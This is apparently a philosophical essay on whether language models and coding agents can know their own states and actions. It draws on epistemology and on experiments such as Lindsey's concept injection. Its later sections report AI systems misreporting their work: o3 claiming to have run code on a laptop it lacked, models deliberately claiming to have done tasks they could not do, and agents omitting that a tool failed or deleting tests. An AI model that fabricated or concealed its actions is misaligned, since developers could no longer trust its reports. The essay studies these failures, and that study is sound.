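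Goldman suggested in 1992 that people keep mental lists of methods they approve and disapprove of, and judge a belief by which list its source most resembles. Clairvoyance resembles telepathy and other methods people disapprove of, so Norman's belief seems unjustified even though his clairvoyance is reliable in the story. If Goldman is right, our reactions to an AI system's self-reports may depend more on which methods we already approve of than on the system itself.

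Lyons concedes that reliability isn't enough to justify a belief that doesn't come from inference. The belief must also come from a system that developed through a mixture of learning and innate constraints, as human vision did. Norman's power presumably came from an accident or a prank, and Truetemp's came from a surgeon, so neither seems to meet this condition. A reporting ability that developed during a network's training arguably does, with the network's design supplying the innate constraints. An ability that engineers added after training would be more like Truetemp's device.

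Goldman also suggested that Norman's belief is justified at first but loses its justification because of other things Norman should take into account. Similarly, someone who sees a red vase can lose her justification for believing it is red if a friend tells her that it is a white vase under red light. Oddly, this reply implies that a language model trained on less text about language models could know more about itself. Training text contains many statements that chatbots can't see their own workings, and if a model has learned to accept those statements, they may undermine even a reliable report.

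An agent cannot remove the doubt by checking its reports against a log it wrote itself. Jonathan Vogel's example of Roxanne illustrates the mistake. Roxanne believes whatever her fuel gauge reads. Each time she looks, she notes that the gauge reads "full" and that the tank is full, and after many such notes she concludes that the gauge is reliable. But she learns the tank's level only from the gauge, so her notes would match it even if it were wrong. A real test would compare the agent's reports with the surrounding program's own record of the agent's commands.

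BonJour and Lehrer's cases are persuasive partly because the powers in them are so strange. Small children know that they are hungry without having any reason to trust their sense of hunger, so detecting something can give knowledge even to someone who has no reason to trust the detector. The cases do show that the believer and her audience are in different positions. A reliable agent may know that it deleted a test without having any reason to trust itself, but the developer who reads its report needs a reason to trust it.

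### Shoemaker's self-blind person

Sydney Shoemaker rejected the idea that we detect our own beliefs. According to the University of Notre Dame's *A guide to Shoemaker's 'Self-knowledge and inner sense'*, one version of this idea treats awareness of a mental state as like seeing an object, such as a glass on a table. Shoemaker argued that if this were so, the inner sense could fail by itself, just as a person can be blind without being any less intelligent or rational. There could then be a "self-blind" person who reasoned perfectly well and understood what beliefs are, but could find out what she believed only by watching her own behaviour or studying her brain.

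Shoemaker held that a rational person can't be self-blind. One of his arguments, described in seminar notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, begins with the claim that a rational person changes her beliefs in response to new experience so that they fit together. Suppose a programmer believes that every date in a file starts with the day, and then finds one that starts with the month. Shoemaker thinks she can resolve the conflict rationally only if she knows that she holds the conflicting beliefs.

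One objection is that beliefs might adjust to one another automatically, without the person knowing anything about it. According to the notes, some behaviour isn't like this. If the programmer runs an experiment to find out which of her beliefs is wrong, that makes sense only if she believes she has those beliefs. This doesn't seem quite right, because she could run the same experiment if she wondered how the dates are stored, which is a question about the file and not about her. Likewise, a coding agent that runs another command after a surprising result may be representing only the file.

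Armstrong was closer to Shoemaker on this point than their dispute suggests. He thought purposeful thinking would be impossible without information about one's current state of mind. But as *Armstrong's Just-so Story about Consciousness* (2021) observes, this makes awareness of one's thoughts look like part of being rational, which is what opponents of inner sense believe. The chapter also raises the worry that a mind could be sensitive to its own states without the person being aware of them.

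As an alternative to detection, Shoemaker proposed that if a person is rational and has the right concepts, believing something already amounts to believing that she believes it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge*. On this view, the two beliefs aren't really separate, so there is no causal gap between them in which an error could arise.

Even if Shoemaker is right about beliefs, his argument covers only states that a rational being must keep track of to be rational. A language model wouldn't be irrational for being unaware of its activations, just as people aren't irrational for being unaware of what their neurons are doing. Reports about either would still have to come from detection or inference. Language models might even be self-blind in Shoemaker's sense, if they revised their conclusions sensibly but couldn't say what they had concluded without rereading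 their own text. He could reply that such a system isn't rational in the way he meant, but he would need to explain what it lacks without pointing to its self-blindness.

### Two reports from Gemini

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, apply something close to Armstrong's idea to AI. They propose that a language model's self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. The definition doesn't require consciousness or especially direct access. They illustrate it with two reports from Google's Gemini models.

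In one example, Comșa and Shanahan asked a model to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. It listed six steps, from brainstorming to revision, and claimed to have read the poem aloud several times, which it had no way of doing. Some of the other steps could loosely correspond to what the model did, since the rhymes in the opening lines did influence the later ones. But Comșa and Shanahan think the best explanation by far is that the model was imitating how people talk about writing, so they don't count the report as introspection.

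The other report concerned temperature. A language model gives each possible next token a probability, and the program then picks one with a degree of randomness set by the temperature. Raising the temperature makes the text less predictable and can make it garbled. The user can change the setting between conversations, so the model can't have learned its current value in training.

When asked directly about its temperature, Gemini usually denied having one and sometimes took the question to be about body heat. It did better when Comșa and Shanahan asked it to write a sentence about elephants and then judge whether its temperature was high or low. At a low setting, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth, called this factual and unsurprising, and answered "LOW". At a high setting, it wrote about relentless hordes and "quivering scents", and answered "HIGH". Comșa and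 Shanahan count this as a minimal case of introspection because the temperature affected the sentence and the sentence led to the answer.

They chose these examples to clarify a concept, and they say the model's judgment wasn't always right. But a reliabilist would want to know how often it was right, because guessing between two possible answers is right about half the time. A report can meet their definition on one occasion and still come from a process too unreliable for knowledge.

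The definition also needs to specify the right sort of cause, a problem that *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* mentions in passing. Suppose a high temperature garbles a model's text, a developer notices and types "Your temperature is too high", and the model repeats this. The temperature has caused an accurate report of itself, but only through the developer. Jack Lindsey's stricter criteria exclude this case by requiring the causal route to stay inside the model, but they would also exclude the elephant sentence.

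### Missing subjects and mistaken identity

Zakharova (2025), in *Missing the Subject*, argues that accounts like this are too permissive, and gives three reasons.

Zakharova argues that introspection takes time and needs someone who lasts through it. She follows Jonathan Birch, who points out that different machines, perhaps in different data centres, may handle successive steps of one conversation. On this view, only the text of the conversation connects the steps, and text is no substitute for the memories and lasting beliefs that make someone the same person over time. A chatbot that seems to introspect is therefore like a character in a novel whose diary is full of introspection even though the character doesn't exist.

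Comșa and Shanahan anticipate part of this by asking for the sentence and the judgment within a single response, which they treat as the work of one entity. A defender can add that the text isn't the only connection within a response, because the model also draws on activations from earlier positions when it writes a new token. It's also hard to see why it should matter which building the computer is in. *Missing the Subject* mentions that a subject might exist only briefly, and the amnesic patient HM could presumably still tell what he was thinking. The diary comparison is more troubling, but it is a reason to doubt that the model has mental states at all, whether or not they last.

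Zakharova's second objection is harder to answer. If someone feels hungry, it makes no sense for her to think, as Shoemaker put it, "Someone is hungry all right, but is it me?" Many philosophers consider immunity to this kind of mistake a mark of introspection. Gemini's judgment about its temperature lacks this immunity because the model worked from a sentence that anyone could read, and it could have judged another model's sentence in the same way. Zakharova compares it to a person who rereads a muddled paragraph she wrote about elephants and concludes, perhaps correctly but without introspecting, that she must have been anxious.

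This seems correct about the temperature case, and Comșa and Shanahan's best reply is probably to give up the word "introspection" there. The model could still *know* its temperature. A woman who sees in a mirror that her collar is crooked knows that it is, although she could have mistaken someone else's reflection for her own. This kind of self-knowledge is open to a distinctive error, mistaken identity, as when a coding agent reads another session's transcript and takes it for its own.

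The objection also doesn't apply to every possible report. If a state inside the network caused a report directly, without passing through any text, the model wouldn't need to work out whose state it was. It might still fail to connect the state with the word "I". *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* points out that models learn mostly from text written by people, in which "I" almost never refers to the model, so a model that could detect its own states would have little reason to mention them when continuing a sentence that begins with "I". Later training, in which models learn from their own responses, may give it some reason.

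Finally, Zakharova objects that self-monitoring is widespread. The human body regulates its sweating without introspection. A smart heating system tracks the temperature in every room, adjusts itself and sends reports to its owner's phone, and nobody thinks that it introspects. She argues that requiring introspection to monitor *mental* states doesn't help, because exactly the same mechanism could monitor non-mental ones.

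A reliabilist can accept all of this. On Armstrong's account, a thermometer and a person who knows the temperature are both reliable, but the thermometer lacks knowledge because it has no beliefs. If the heating system lacks knowledge for the same reason, then a mechanism no more elaborate could give knowledge to something that did have beliefs. But the reliabilist's case for AI self-knowledge then depends heavily on whether a model's reports express beliefs, and measuring how often the reports are true cannot show that they do.

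## Self-knowledge as making up one's mind

If someone asks you whether there will be a third world war, you think about governments and armies. Gareth Evans observed in 1982 that you do the same if she asks whether you *believe* there will be one. You don't search your mind for a belief about war. Philosophers call this feature of belief "transparency". A person answers "Do I believe that p?" by considering whether p is true. Gwynne (2020) notes that thinking about the weather can put someone in a position to know whether she believes it will snow.

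This is puzzling, because the weather isn't evidence about anyone's mind. She may have a false belief about whether it will snow, or no belief at all. Rationalists explain transparency by saying that she knows what she thinks by making up her mind about the snow, rather than by detecting her belief.

### Moran on avowal

Richard Moran gave the best-known version of this idea. *Precis of Authority and Estrangement* (Moran 2004) distinguishes two kinds of question a person can ask about herself. "What was I about to do?" is a theoretical question, which she answers by discovering what was already true. "What am I going to do now?" is a deliberative question, which she answers by deciding. "What do I believe about this?" can be either. When she answers it by considering the subject matter rather than herself, Moran calls her answer an avowal.

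But what entitles her to answer a question about her mind by thinking about something else? Moran (2004), in *Replies to Heal, Reginster, Wilson, and Lear*, gives an argument that comes to this:

1. When someone considers whether p, she reaches a conclusion by weighing the reasons for and against p.
2. She is entitled to assume that her conclusion determines whether she believes p.
3. So she can say whether she believes p by considering p, without any evidence about herself.

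Moran defends the second premise by asking what the point of reasoning would be without it. Suppose a programmer goes through the evidence and concludes that the fault is in the date parser. If she then had to find out by some other means whether she believed this, her reasoning wouldn't have settled anything for her.

Likewise, a person says what she will do by deciding what to do. In an example of Anscombe's, someone announces, "I am going to bed at midnight." Moran points out that she is committed to its happening, even though she isn't predicting it from her past habits. If a friend doubts her, she can't sensibly reply, "True, I never keep such resolutions, but I'm going to bed at midnight."

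Her friend can treat the resolution as evidence of what she will do, but she can't rely on it that way, because keeping it is up to her. Moran takes this point from Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a gambler who has resolved to quit and finds, back at the table, that the resolution won't stop him unless he renews it. A coding agent that has written "I will leave the tests alone" has that sentence in its input for the rest of the session. The tests would stay untouched whether the agent used the sentence to predict what comes next in a transcript of this kind or stood by the decision.

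### The patient and her analyst

Moran's main example against treating all self-knowledge as detection is a patient in psychoanalysis. Her analyst persuades her, with good evidence from her dreams and behaviour, that she believes another child in her family betrayed her. She can now report that belief. But when she asks herself whether the other child did betray her, she answers no or can't tell, so she can't avow the belief.

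If she put both thoughts into words, she would say something like "I believe he betrayed me, but he didn't." Both halves could be true, but nobody can comfortably assert them together. Philosophers call this Moore's paradox, after G. E. Moore.

Moran argues that her trouble would remain even if she didn't have to rely on an analyst. He imagines someone who knows her own attitudes at once, without inference and more accurately than anyone else could, but who still can't learn them by considering whether they are true. He compares this to reading one's own mind by telepathy. Such a person would always be right about what she believed, but each belief would still strike her as a fact about somebody who happened to be her.

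The patient, then, can detect her belief accurately without endorsing it. Ordinarily, if she says she believes he betrayed her, she is also claiming that he did, so others can ask for her reasons, and she can give up the belief if they are bad. Here she makes no such claim and has no reasons to offer. A reliabilist can accept everything Moran says about her and still insist that she knows what she believes, because Moran himself describes detection and avowal as two routes to the same fact.

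A coding agent could be in her position. Suppose a developer gives it a device that reads its activations and accurately reports that the agent represents the parser as the source of a fault. When the developer asks where the fault is, the agent considers the code and answers that it is in the database. The agent could then correctly report, "I believe the fault is in the parser," while telling the developer to look elsewhere. For many purposes the developer would want that report, perhaps more than the agent's own opinion about the database, but she couldn't get the agent to defend it.

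### Burge on critical reasoning

Tyler Burge argued in 1996 that at least one kind of reasoning, critical reasoning, requires self-knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Externalism and Self-Knowledge* defines critical reasoning as reasoning in which a person is aware of her reasons as reasons. For example, a programmer reasons critically if she notices that she believes every date starts with the day only because the dates in the first file did, and decides that one file isn't enough evidence.

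Burge doesn't claim that she needs evidence about what she believes. She has what he calls an entitlement, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* explains as a warrant that doesn't consist in having reasons. Small children are entitled to trust their eyes, for example, although they couldn't explain why vision is trustworthy. An entitlement requires a reliable ability, but Burge denies that it consists purely in reliability. His argument runs roughly as follows:

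1. People sometimes reason critically, and this makes their reasoning more reasonable.
2. Reviewing one's attitudes couldn't make one's reasoning more reasonable unless one's judgments about those attitudes were themselves reasonable and normally true.
3. So people are entitled to their judgments about their own attitudes, and those judgments are normally true.

If the programmer had no warrant for thinking her belief rested on one file, giving up the belief on that ground would be no more reasonable than giving it up at random.

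Burge also thinks that such judgments can't go wrong in the way perception can. Someone with perfect eyesight may misjudge a colour because of odd lighting. Burge calls this kind of error, which isn't due to any fault in the person, brute error. According to *Burge on our privileged access to the external world*, he argues that judgments about one's own attitudes must be immune to brute error if they are to play their role in critical reasoning. On his view, people can still be wrong about what they think, but only because they have misused their ability to judge it or that ability has malfunctioned. Defending this strong claim requires some way of recognising a malfunction other than by the error it produces.

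Byrd, in *Why Critical Reasoning Might Not Require Self-knowledge*, doubts that reflection makes people much more rational. He says people often feel in control of their reasoning when they are reasoning badly, as they do about politics. This is true, but Burge's first premise requires only that reflection sometimes improves reasoning, and Byrd grants that it is often useful. Byrd also objects to Burge calling our relation to our attitudes "rationally immediate", because everything in the brain depends on further processing. Burge can reply that a judgment is immediate in his sense if it doesn't rest on a further reason, even if it depends on further processing in the brain.

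Burge's argument is harder to apply to machines because it starts from the premise that we do reason critically. A coding agent may write, "I assumed the day comes first because the first file was like that, so I should check the others." This looks just like critical reasoning, but someone who doubts that the agent knows its own assumptions will also doubt that it is reviewing them. It may only be producing the kind of text that reviewers write. The argument shows what the agent must have *if* it reasons critically, so it can't also show that the agent does.

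### Boyle on believing knowingly

Moran doesn't think that deliberating makes a person aware of her belief. As Moran says, someone working out whether her neighbours own a dog may be thinking only about the neighbours. His account explains how she can answer the question about her belief if it comes up. Matthew Boyle thinks she was aware of her belief all along. His view can be set out like this:

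1. A rational person's belief that p is her answer to the question whether p, an answer she holds for reasons.
2. She can't hold an answer in this way without being aware, at least tacitly, that it is her answer.
3. So in believing p, she is already aware of believing p.

Boyle thinks that when someone says "I believe the neighbours own a dog", she already knew she believed this and is putting that knowledge into words. Like Shoemaker, he denies that the belief and the knowledge of it are two separate states.

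The obvious objection is that dogs and infants have beliefs but no idea what a belief is. Boyle restricts his claim to rational creatures, whose beliefs he takes to be of a different kind. The analyst's patient is a harder case for him, because she is rational and was unaware of her belief until the analyst pointed it out. He could say that her belief is defective because it isn't her answer to any question. That seems a fair description of her, but it means we can't tell whether a belief comes with awareness of it until we know that the belief isn't defective.

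If Boyle is right, we can't sensibly grant that a language model has beliefs just like ours and then look for an extra mechanism that makes it aware of them. Either its beliefs are answers it holds for reasons, and awareness of them comes with holding them, or they are more like the beliefs of a dog, which can believe something without being aware that it does.

### Marcus on action as judgment

Someone could know what she has decided and still not know what she is doing. In *Practical Knowledge as Knowledge of a Normative Judgment*, Marcus tries to close this gap by arguing that an intentional action *is* a judgment about what to do. He takes the idea from Aristotle, who held that practical reasoning concludes in an action. On this view, a person's walking her dog is itself her judgment that the dog is to be walked, rather than something she does on the basis of a separate judgment. So if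 she knows her judgments about what to do without observing herself, she knows her action that way too.

People seem to judge that they should do things and then not do them. Marcus lists this and several other difficulties without trying to settle them, and concentrates on an objection about perception. In his example, he is building a penguin out of Lego when his sister rings and asks what he is doing. He can tell her without looking at the penguin. But he can't build it without looking, and if the flipper has fallen off behind his back, surely he needs his eyes to know that he is *actually* building a penguin. So without looking, he seems to know only what he is trying to do, not what is happening.

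Marcus answers that whether he is "actually" building it is a different question, about whether his plan is working. He would answer that question by looking, as his sister would if she were in the room. But both of them would take for granted that he is up to building a penguin. For Marcus, being up to it is the action itself, and he knows that part without looking. He has to look in order to build a penguin, but looking isn't how he knows that he is building one.

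This works well enough when work on the penguin is going well. Davidson's carbon copier is a harder case, since he seems to need to check his copies. Marcus replies, much as Thompson and Small do, that either the copier isn't making ten copies intentionally or he is ready to check and try again. Marcus's more interesting reply is that practical knowledge needn't meet the usual standard, on which someone knows something only if she couldn't easily have been wrong. It requires instead that the agent couldn't easily have *failed*, which her know-how ensures.

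Piñeros Glasscock's building director is a problem for this last reply. His electrician is so reliable that he couldn't easily have failed to get the wiring done, yet he doesn't seem to know about it. Marcus could insist that the director does know, but then the director would know about the wiring while being just as sure about the plumbing, which he is wrong about.

Marcus also discusses an objection from Matthias Haase about the past. Someone in the middle of building a penguin must have built part of it already, and she normally knows this because she did it. Haase's example is a man who knows the spatula is in the drawer because he put it there. He doesn't remember somebody putting it there and then work out that it was him. Marcus replies that memory preserves the kind of knowledge a person originally had. Someone who put the spatula away still knows where it is by having put it there,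 just as someone who saw a purple house this morning still knows its colour by having seen it.

If this is right, it matters how an AI system keeps track of its own work. A coding agent that resumes work from a summary alone learns that it edited the parser by reading the summary, as anyone else would. Within a single stretch of text, a model can also draw on activations from earlier steps, which might preserve something closer to what Marcus has in mind.

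### Minds that we don't make up

Jane Heal objects to Moran that, to a large extent, "we have our minds formed for us" by factors beyond our control. When someone walks into her kitchen and sees a kettle, she doesn't deliberate about whether it is there. Moran agrees that most beliefs don't come from deliberation. He thinks she has no choice about believing in the kettle because she has no reason to doubt her eyes. If she learned that she was in an experiment and that some of what she saw would be unreal, she might withhold belief. When Moran says that her belief is up to her, he means only that it is open to reasons, even though she didn't reason her way to it.

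Some attitudes, however, don't respond to a person's reasons. Someone with a phobia of spiders may be sure that a spider is harmless and still be terrified of it. If she answered "Am I afraid?" by considering whether there was anything to fear, she would get the wrong answer. Similarly, Moran says that a person can recognise that a trip to Geneva would be worth wanting but have no wish to go.

Moran accepts that transparency fails in such cases. He holds that a person has first-person authority only to the extent that her reasons determine her attitudes, and he describes this as a "partial, fragile, and imperfect" human capacity. That is reasonable, but if transparency works only for some attitudes, he must explain what entitles her to rely on it in a particular case. If she needs evidence that this attitude responds to her reasons, she has to observe herself again. Moran answers that she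 may assume it does unless something suggests otherwise, because nobody could reason without that assumption. A reliabilist will say that the assumption is a good one because it is usually true.

### Byrne's inference

Alex Byrne accepts transparency but denies that it has anything special to do with agency. He thinks people know their beliefs by following the rule "if p, believe that you believe that p." For example, someone considers the weather, concludes that it will snow, and infers that she believes it will snow.

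Byrne points out that the rule can hardly lead her to a false conclusion, though it looks like a terrible inference because snow tomorrow is no sign of what anybody believes today. To apply the rule, she must first take it to be true that it will snow. Taking it to be true is believing it, so her conclusion about herself is correct even if she is wrong about the snow.

The rule works equally well for beliefs that nobody deliberated about, such as the belief in the kettle. It also needs no special faculty, only the ability to reason about the world and the concept of belief. Byrne offers a similar rule for intention. If someone takes it that she will go to bed at midnight, she may infer that she intends to, unless she believes it on the basis of evidence. (She may also expect to wear out her shoes on a long walk, but she expects that because of what happens to shoes, and doesn't intend it.)

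Boyle objects that a person who followed Byrne's rule would still be discovering a fact about herself. She would move from "it will snow" to "I believe it will snow" without seeing how the two are connected. This seems right about someone who followed the rule blindly. She may not fully understand her knowledge of what she believes, but it is less clear that the knowledge itself is missing anything.

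The outcome of this argument matters a great deal for AI. A language model could follow Byrne's rule with a very simple mechanism. If it has concluded that the fault is in the parser, it only has to put "I believe that" in front of that conclusion, and the self-report will be true provided the conclusion really is a belief. But it may not be. If a model attributes the fault to the parser under one wording of the developer's question and to the database under another, the rule produces two confident self-reports, and it isn't obvious that either describes anything more lasting than an answer to a prompt.

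### What a rationalist would ask of an AI system

Moran's and Burge's accounts of human self-knowledge suggest a test for AI. A system's answer to "What are you doing, and why?" should express the reasons it is acting on, and both the answer and the action should change when those reasons are defeated.

Suppose a coding agent says, "I'm changing the parser and not the test, because the specification puts the day first." The developer tells it that the specification is out of date and the new one puts the month first. If the agent was acting on the reason it gave, it should stop changing the parser and say why. If it apologises and carries on with the same edit, the reason it gave wasn't what was guiding it. If it switches to editing the test but still cites the old specification, its explanation no longer matches what it is doing.

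An agent could also change course just because a user objected, as many models do. So the developer should also try an objection that doesn't bear on the agent's reason, such as that the file has an ugly name. An agent that acts on its reasons should keep changing the parser. Even an agent that gives way only to good objections might be acting on a different reason from the one it states, so researchers have devised experiments to test whether the reasons agents state are the ones they act on.

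People often misstate their own reasons, so it would be unfair to demand perfection from an AI system. Moran requires only that people's reasons determine their attitudes often enough for them to assume that they do. An AI system might likewise meet this requirement when choosing which function to edit but not when explaining why it prefers one coding style to another.

Philosophers disagree about whether language models can meet such a requirement. At one extreme, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue in *Going Whole Hog* (2025) that a system which answers questions must have the beliefs and intentions that answering requires. If they are right, language models have reasons that an avowal could express. A model's answers might still not express those reasons, since even a person with beliefs and intentions can misstate why she acted.

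At the other extreme, Goddu, Noë and Thompson claim that language models do nothing at all. If that is right, models don't act for reasons, so their answers have no such reasons to express. Broersen objects more specifically that chatbots don't base their behaviour on what they know, which amounts to denying that their conclusions determine what they do. The test with the specification bears directly on his claim. If an agent reliably changed its edits when, and only when, someone defeated the reason it had given, Broersen would have to explain why that isn't basing its behaviour on what it knows.

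Zakharova's doubts about whether a chatbot lasts long enough to introspect may apply more strongly to avowal. Someone who avows an intention takes responsibility for it, and others can hold her to it later. A coding agent that promises to run the tests can do so within the session, and the developer can reasonably complain if it doesn't. But if it says "I'll never delete a test again", the next session may start with no trace of the promise. The agent could then neither keep nor break it, unless somebody had written it into the instructions.

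## Whether models know which actions they are taking

A coding agent that has just edited a date parser can usually report the edit, but the edit is recorded in its input, where anyone could read it. In Anscombe's example, a man pumping water knows that he is pumping without having to watch his arm. If the agent learns what it has done by reading its transcript, it has at best what Anscombe called speculative knowledge, however accurate its reports are.

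Everything a language model writes goes back into its input, so it is hard to keep the model from learning about its actions by reading its own words. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) mentions a model that a user has tricked into ignoring its safety training. The model may notice that something is wrong because its recent replies look strange, but anyone reading them could notice that too. Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, doesn't count this as introspection, because the internal state affects the model's report only through the words the model has already written.

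An experimenter can test whether a model's account of its action comes only from the transcript by keeping the transcript fixed and changing only what happens inside the network before the action. If the account then changes, the transcript can't explain the change.

### "Did you mean to say that?"

Lindsey gave Claude models a sentence, such as one about an old clock ticking on a wall, and asked which word came to mind. He then filled in the reply himself with an unrelated word, such as "bread", so that the transcript showed the model saying it. Next, he asked whether the model had meant to say that or whether it was an accident. The models typically called it an accident, which was right in the sense that they hadn't chosen the word.

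That answer alone shows very little, because "bread" is an odd response to a sentence about a clock, and someone who had only the transcript might also guess that it was a slip. So Lindsey repeated the test, this time adding a pattern that roughly represents bread to the model's activations while it processed the sentence about the clock, before "bread" had appeared in the conversation. He had made the pattern by recording the model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracting its average activations for a hundred other words. The text of the conversation was unchanged, but Claude Opus 4.1 was significantly less likely to call the word an accident.

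Adding any pattern might simply have confused the model, so Lindsey also planted the pattern for a random other word. The effect depended on whether the planted concept matched the word in the reply. He found no similar effect when he planted the matching pattern later, while the model was processing the question about whether it had meant the word. He also checked that models could still copy out the sentence when asked, in case the planted pattern had made them misread it.

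Lindsey used 50 random pairings of sentence and word, and tested nine released Claude models along with versions trained to avoid refusals. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 showed the largest effect, and many of the others showed a smaller one. These comparisons somewhat overstate the effect for every model, because he tried several strengths and many layers of the network and compared the models at their best settings. With 50 trials per setting, some settings will look good by chance. For Opus 4.1, though, the effect appeared across a range of layers just past the middle of the network, which is less likely to happen by chance.

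So Opus 4.1's answer about whether it meant to write a word depends partly on what was happening inside it before the word appeared, not just on the transcript. This is the closest an experiment has come to the question Anscombe started from, since a person who acts intentionally can say whether she meant to do what she did.

### Intention or consistency

Lindsey suggests a simpler explanation than knowledge of an intention. As the model processes the sentence, it is already predicting what will come next. When the next words are its own reply, those predictions normally determine what it says, so he is willing to call them intentions. Later, part of the network may compare the word in the transcript with the earlier prediction and register whether they fit. This most likely happens in the attention heads, the components that let a network use activations from earlier in the text. Such a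 check would be useful for predicting text in general, and especially useful to a chatbot, because people trying to get around its safety training often put words into its replies.

On this reading, the model checks whether the word fits what it was about to say, whereas a person who deliberately says "bread" can know she meant it without comparing the word with a record of her plans.

The two readings differ over what happens when the experiment succeeds. Lindsey has supplied both the word and the planted pattern, so they match, but the pattern didn't produce the word. In a similar example from Davidson, a man shoots at someone and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs that trample the intended victim to death. The model has something like the aim, and the result occurs, but not because the model carried out the aim. A consistency check can't detect this difference, so the model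 reports the word as its own. Anscombe described practical knowledge as "the cause of what it understands", but here the model's state didn't cause what the model reports having done.

Perhaps, though, planting the pattern gives the model an intention to say "bread". The claim to have meant it would then be partly true, even though the model had no chance to act on the intention. Another of Lindsey's experiments makes this more plausible. He planted a pattern during the sentence, asked the same question about which word came to mind, and let the model answer freely. All the models named the planted concept, or something close to it, and, when asked, copied out the sentence correctly, far more often than guessing would allow.

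But for Opus 4.1 that experiment worked best at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network, and planting a pattern there had no effect on whether the model said it had meant the word. The best layer for changing that answer was earlier. Lindsey concludes that the model may use entirely different mechanisms to report what it is thinking about and to check whether its words fit. If so, this counts against the idea that a single representation guides both what a model does and what it says it is doing. An AI system would need such a representation for its know-how to give it knowledge of its action. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a pattern planted at an earlier layer also changes what the later layers compute.

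The model's explanations are less impressive than its yes-or-no answers. When Opus 4.1 accepted the planted word, it also explained how the word had come to mind. In one of Lindsey's examples, the explanation was plausible and the model stood by it. In another, where the word was "bread", the model offered a connection, seemed to find it bizarre and backed down, though the scoring still counted this as a claim to have meant the word. Neither explanation could have been correct, because Lindsey had planted the word. The model was confabulating, or giving a sincere-sounding account without access to the facts. Anscombe thought that a person who acts intentionally can normally say why, and the model did badly at this.

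The experiment fits reliabilism better. Nobody plants patterns in a chatbot in ordinary use, so a check that compares a reply with an earlier prediction might usually give the right answer about whether the model chose its words. But Lindsey's comparison used only words that he had supplied. To find out how reliable the check is, we would also need trials in which the model chose the word itself, to see how often it wrongly denies having done so.

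A model could also go wrong by judging whether a statement is the kind of thing it would say, rather than whether it said it. Lindsey reviews several studies of whether models can recognise their own writing, and their results conflict. Panickssery and colleagues found that models had some ability to do this, which training greatly improved. Davidson and colleagues found that models asked to pick out their own answer tended to choose the one they judged best, regardless of who wrote it. A model that does this may identify its own writing correctly quite often, particularly if it writes well, without keeping track of what it did.

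### Actions that never happened

Some false reports describe actions that the model couldn't have performed. In 2025 the non-profit research lab Transluce tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's model o3. The model had no access to a laptop, but according to TechSpot it claimed to have run code on a 2021 MacBook Pro "outside of ChatGPT" and copied the results into its answer.

This is a worse failure than misdescribing an edit, because o3 had performed no action that it could correct. When Campbell drank from her friend's cup, she was at least drinking something and could switch cups. o3 had learned to write like a programmer, and programmers often write that they ran some code on their own machines. As far as anyone can tell, no detector had misread an internal state. Neil Chowdhury, a researcher at Transluce, suggested that OpenAI may have made such fabrications worse by rewarding its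 reasoning models for successful answers during training.

A model that reports actions it didn't take may still know that it didn't take them, just as a person who says she ran the tests may know that she didn't. Halstead and Westover describe asking o3-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, for the result of some code and insisting that it carry out the algorithm exactly as written. When a task is beyond them, models sometimes claim to have done it anyway. Halstead and Westover point out that an outsider often can't tell whether an older model does this because of a hallucination, a wish to please or deliberate deception. They say the text that reasoning models write before the answer often reveals that the deception was intentional.

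If they are right, some false reports are evidence for a kind of self-knowledge. When a model writes in its reasoning that it can't carry out the algorithm and then tells the user that it has, the reasoning is correct and only the report to the user is false. Researchers who count only the false statements would wrongly attribute them to ignorance. The argument assumes that the reasoning text can be taken at face value, which is far from certain.

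OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes how the company tested the model before release, reports more recent measurements. In one test, OpenAI gave its models coding tasks chosen to elicit dishonesty and counted the misleading statements in their final messages. These included false claims to have completed an action, checked some work, had access to a tool or left a job running in the background. With both models at their highest reasoning setting, the older GPT-5.6 Sol made such statements four times as often as Astra. The ratio does not measure how often either model makes them in ordinary use, because OpenAI picked the tasks for their difficulty and left out the instructions that normally discourage such behaviour.

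In a simpler test, OpenAI set tasks that would normally require a web search, made the search tool unavailable, and recorded how often the model's final message omitted that fact. In the most recent version of the test, the omission rate was 77.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.6% for Astra. Astra's rate stayed at or below 3.3% when OpenAI varied how long the model believed it had to work.

GPT-5.6 Sol could probably tell that it hadn't searched, since its input contained no search results and even a weak model can notice that. The results for GPT-6 Sol, another model in the same family as Astra, support this. OpenAI found no clear improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol in its ability to carry out cyberattacks, yet its failure rate with the broken search tool was almost sixteen times lower. A large gain in honesty without a clear gain in at least one major skill suggests that training changed what the model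 was disposed to say more than what it could find out about itself. The test also counts it as a failure when a model answers from memory and doesn't mention searching. Such a model has misled the user, but it needn't have represented itself as having searched.

These tests therefore don't measure practical knowledge, and they aren't a very good measure of reliable detection either. A low rate of false claims could mean that a model has information about its actions and reports it, or that it has learned to admit limitations when a tool is missing. To separate the two, researchers would have to include tasks where the tool worked, and check that the model doesn't say it was unable to search when it did search.

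### Training models to own up

Some developers have tried to train models to admit what they have done wrong. In November 2025, Anthropic published a study of honesty training that opens with the idea of a "truth serum" for AI, a technique that would make any model truthful to the best of its own knowledge. The techniques that worked best were fine-tuning on general examples of not deceiving people and prompting the model to be honest.

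That phrase, "to the best of its own knowledge", marks a limit on all such training, because making a model more honest can only bring out what it already knows. If general lessons in honesty led a coding agent to report its deleted tests more accurately, this would be some evidence that it already had the information, since nothing in the lessons was about its deletions. If it improved only after training on thousands of its own sessions, labelled with what it had done in each, it might have learned a new way to recognise deletions, which would probably rely on reading its transcript.

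A developer may not care which of these has happened, because an agent that reads its transcript carefully and confesses to every departure from its instructions is useful whether or not it has privileged access to anything. In practice, it matters more whether the agent misses departures or confesses to ones that didn't occur. A trainer who rewards confession too generously will get more false confessions while trying to reduce missed departures.

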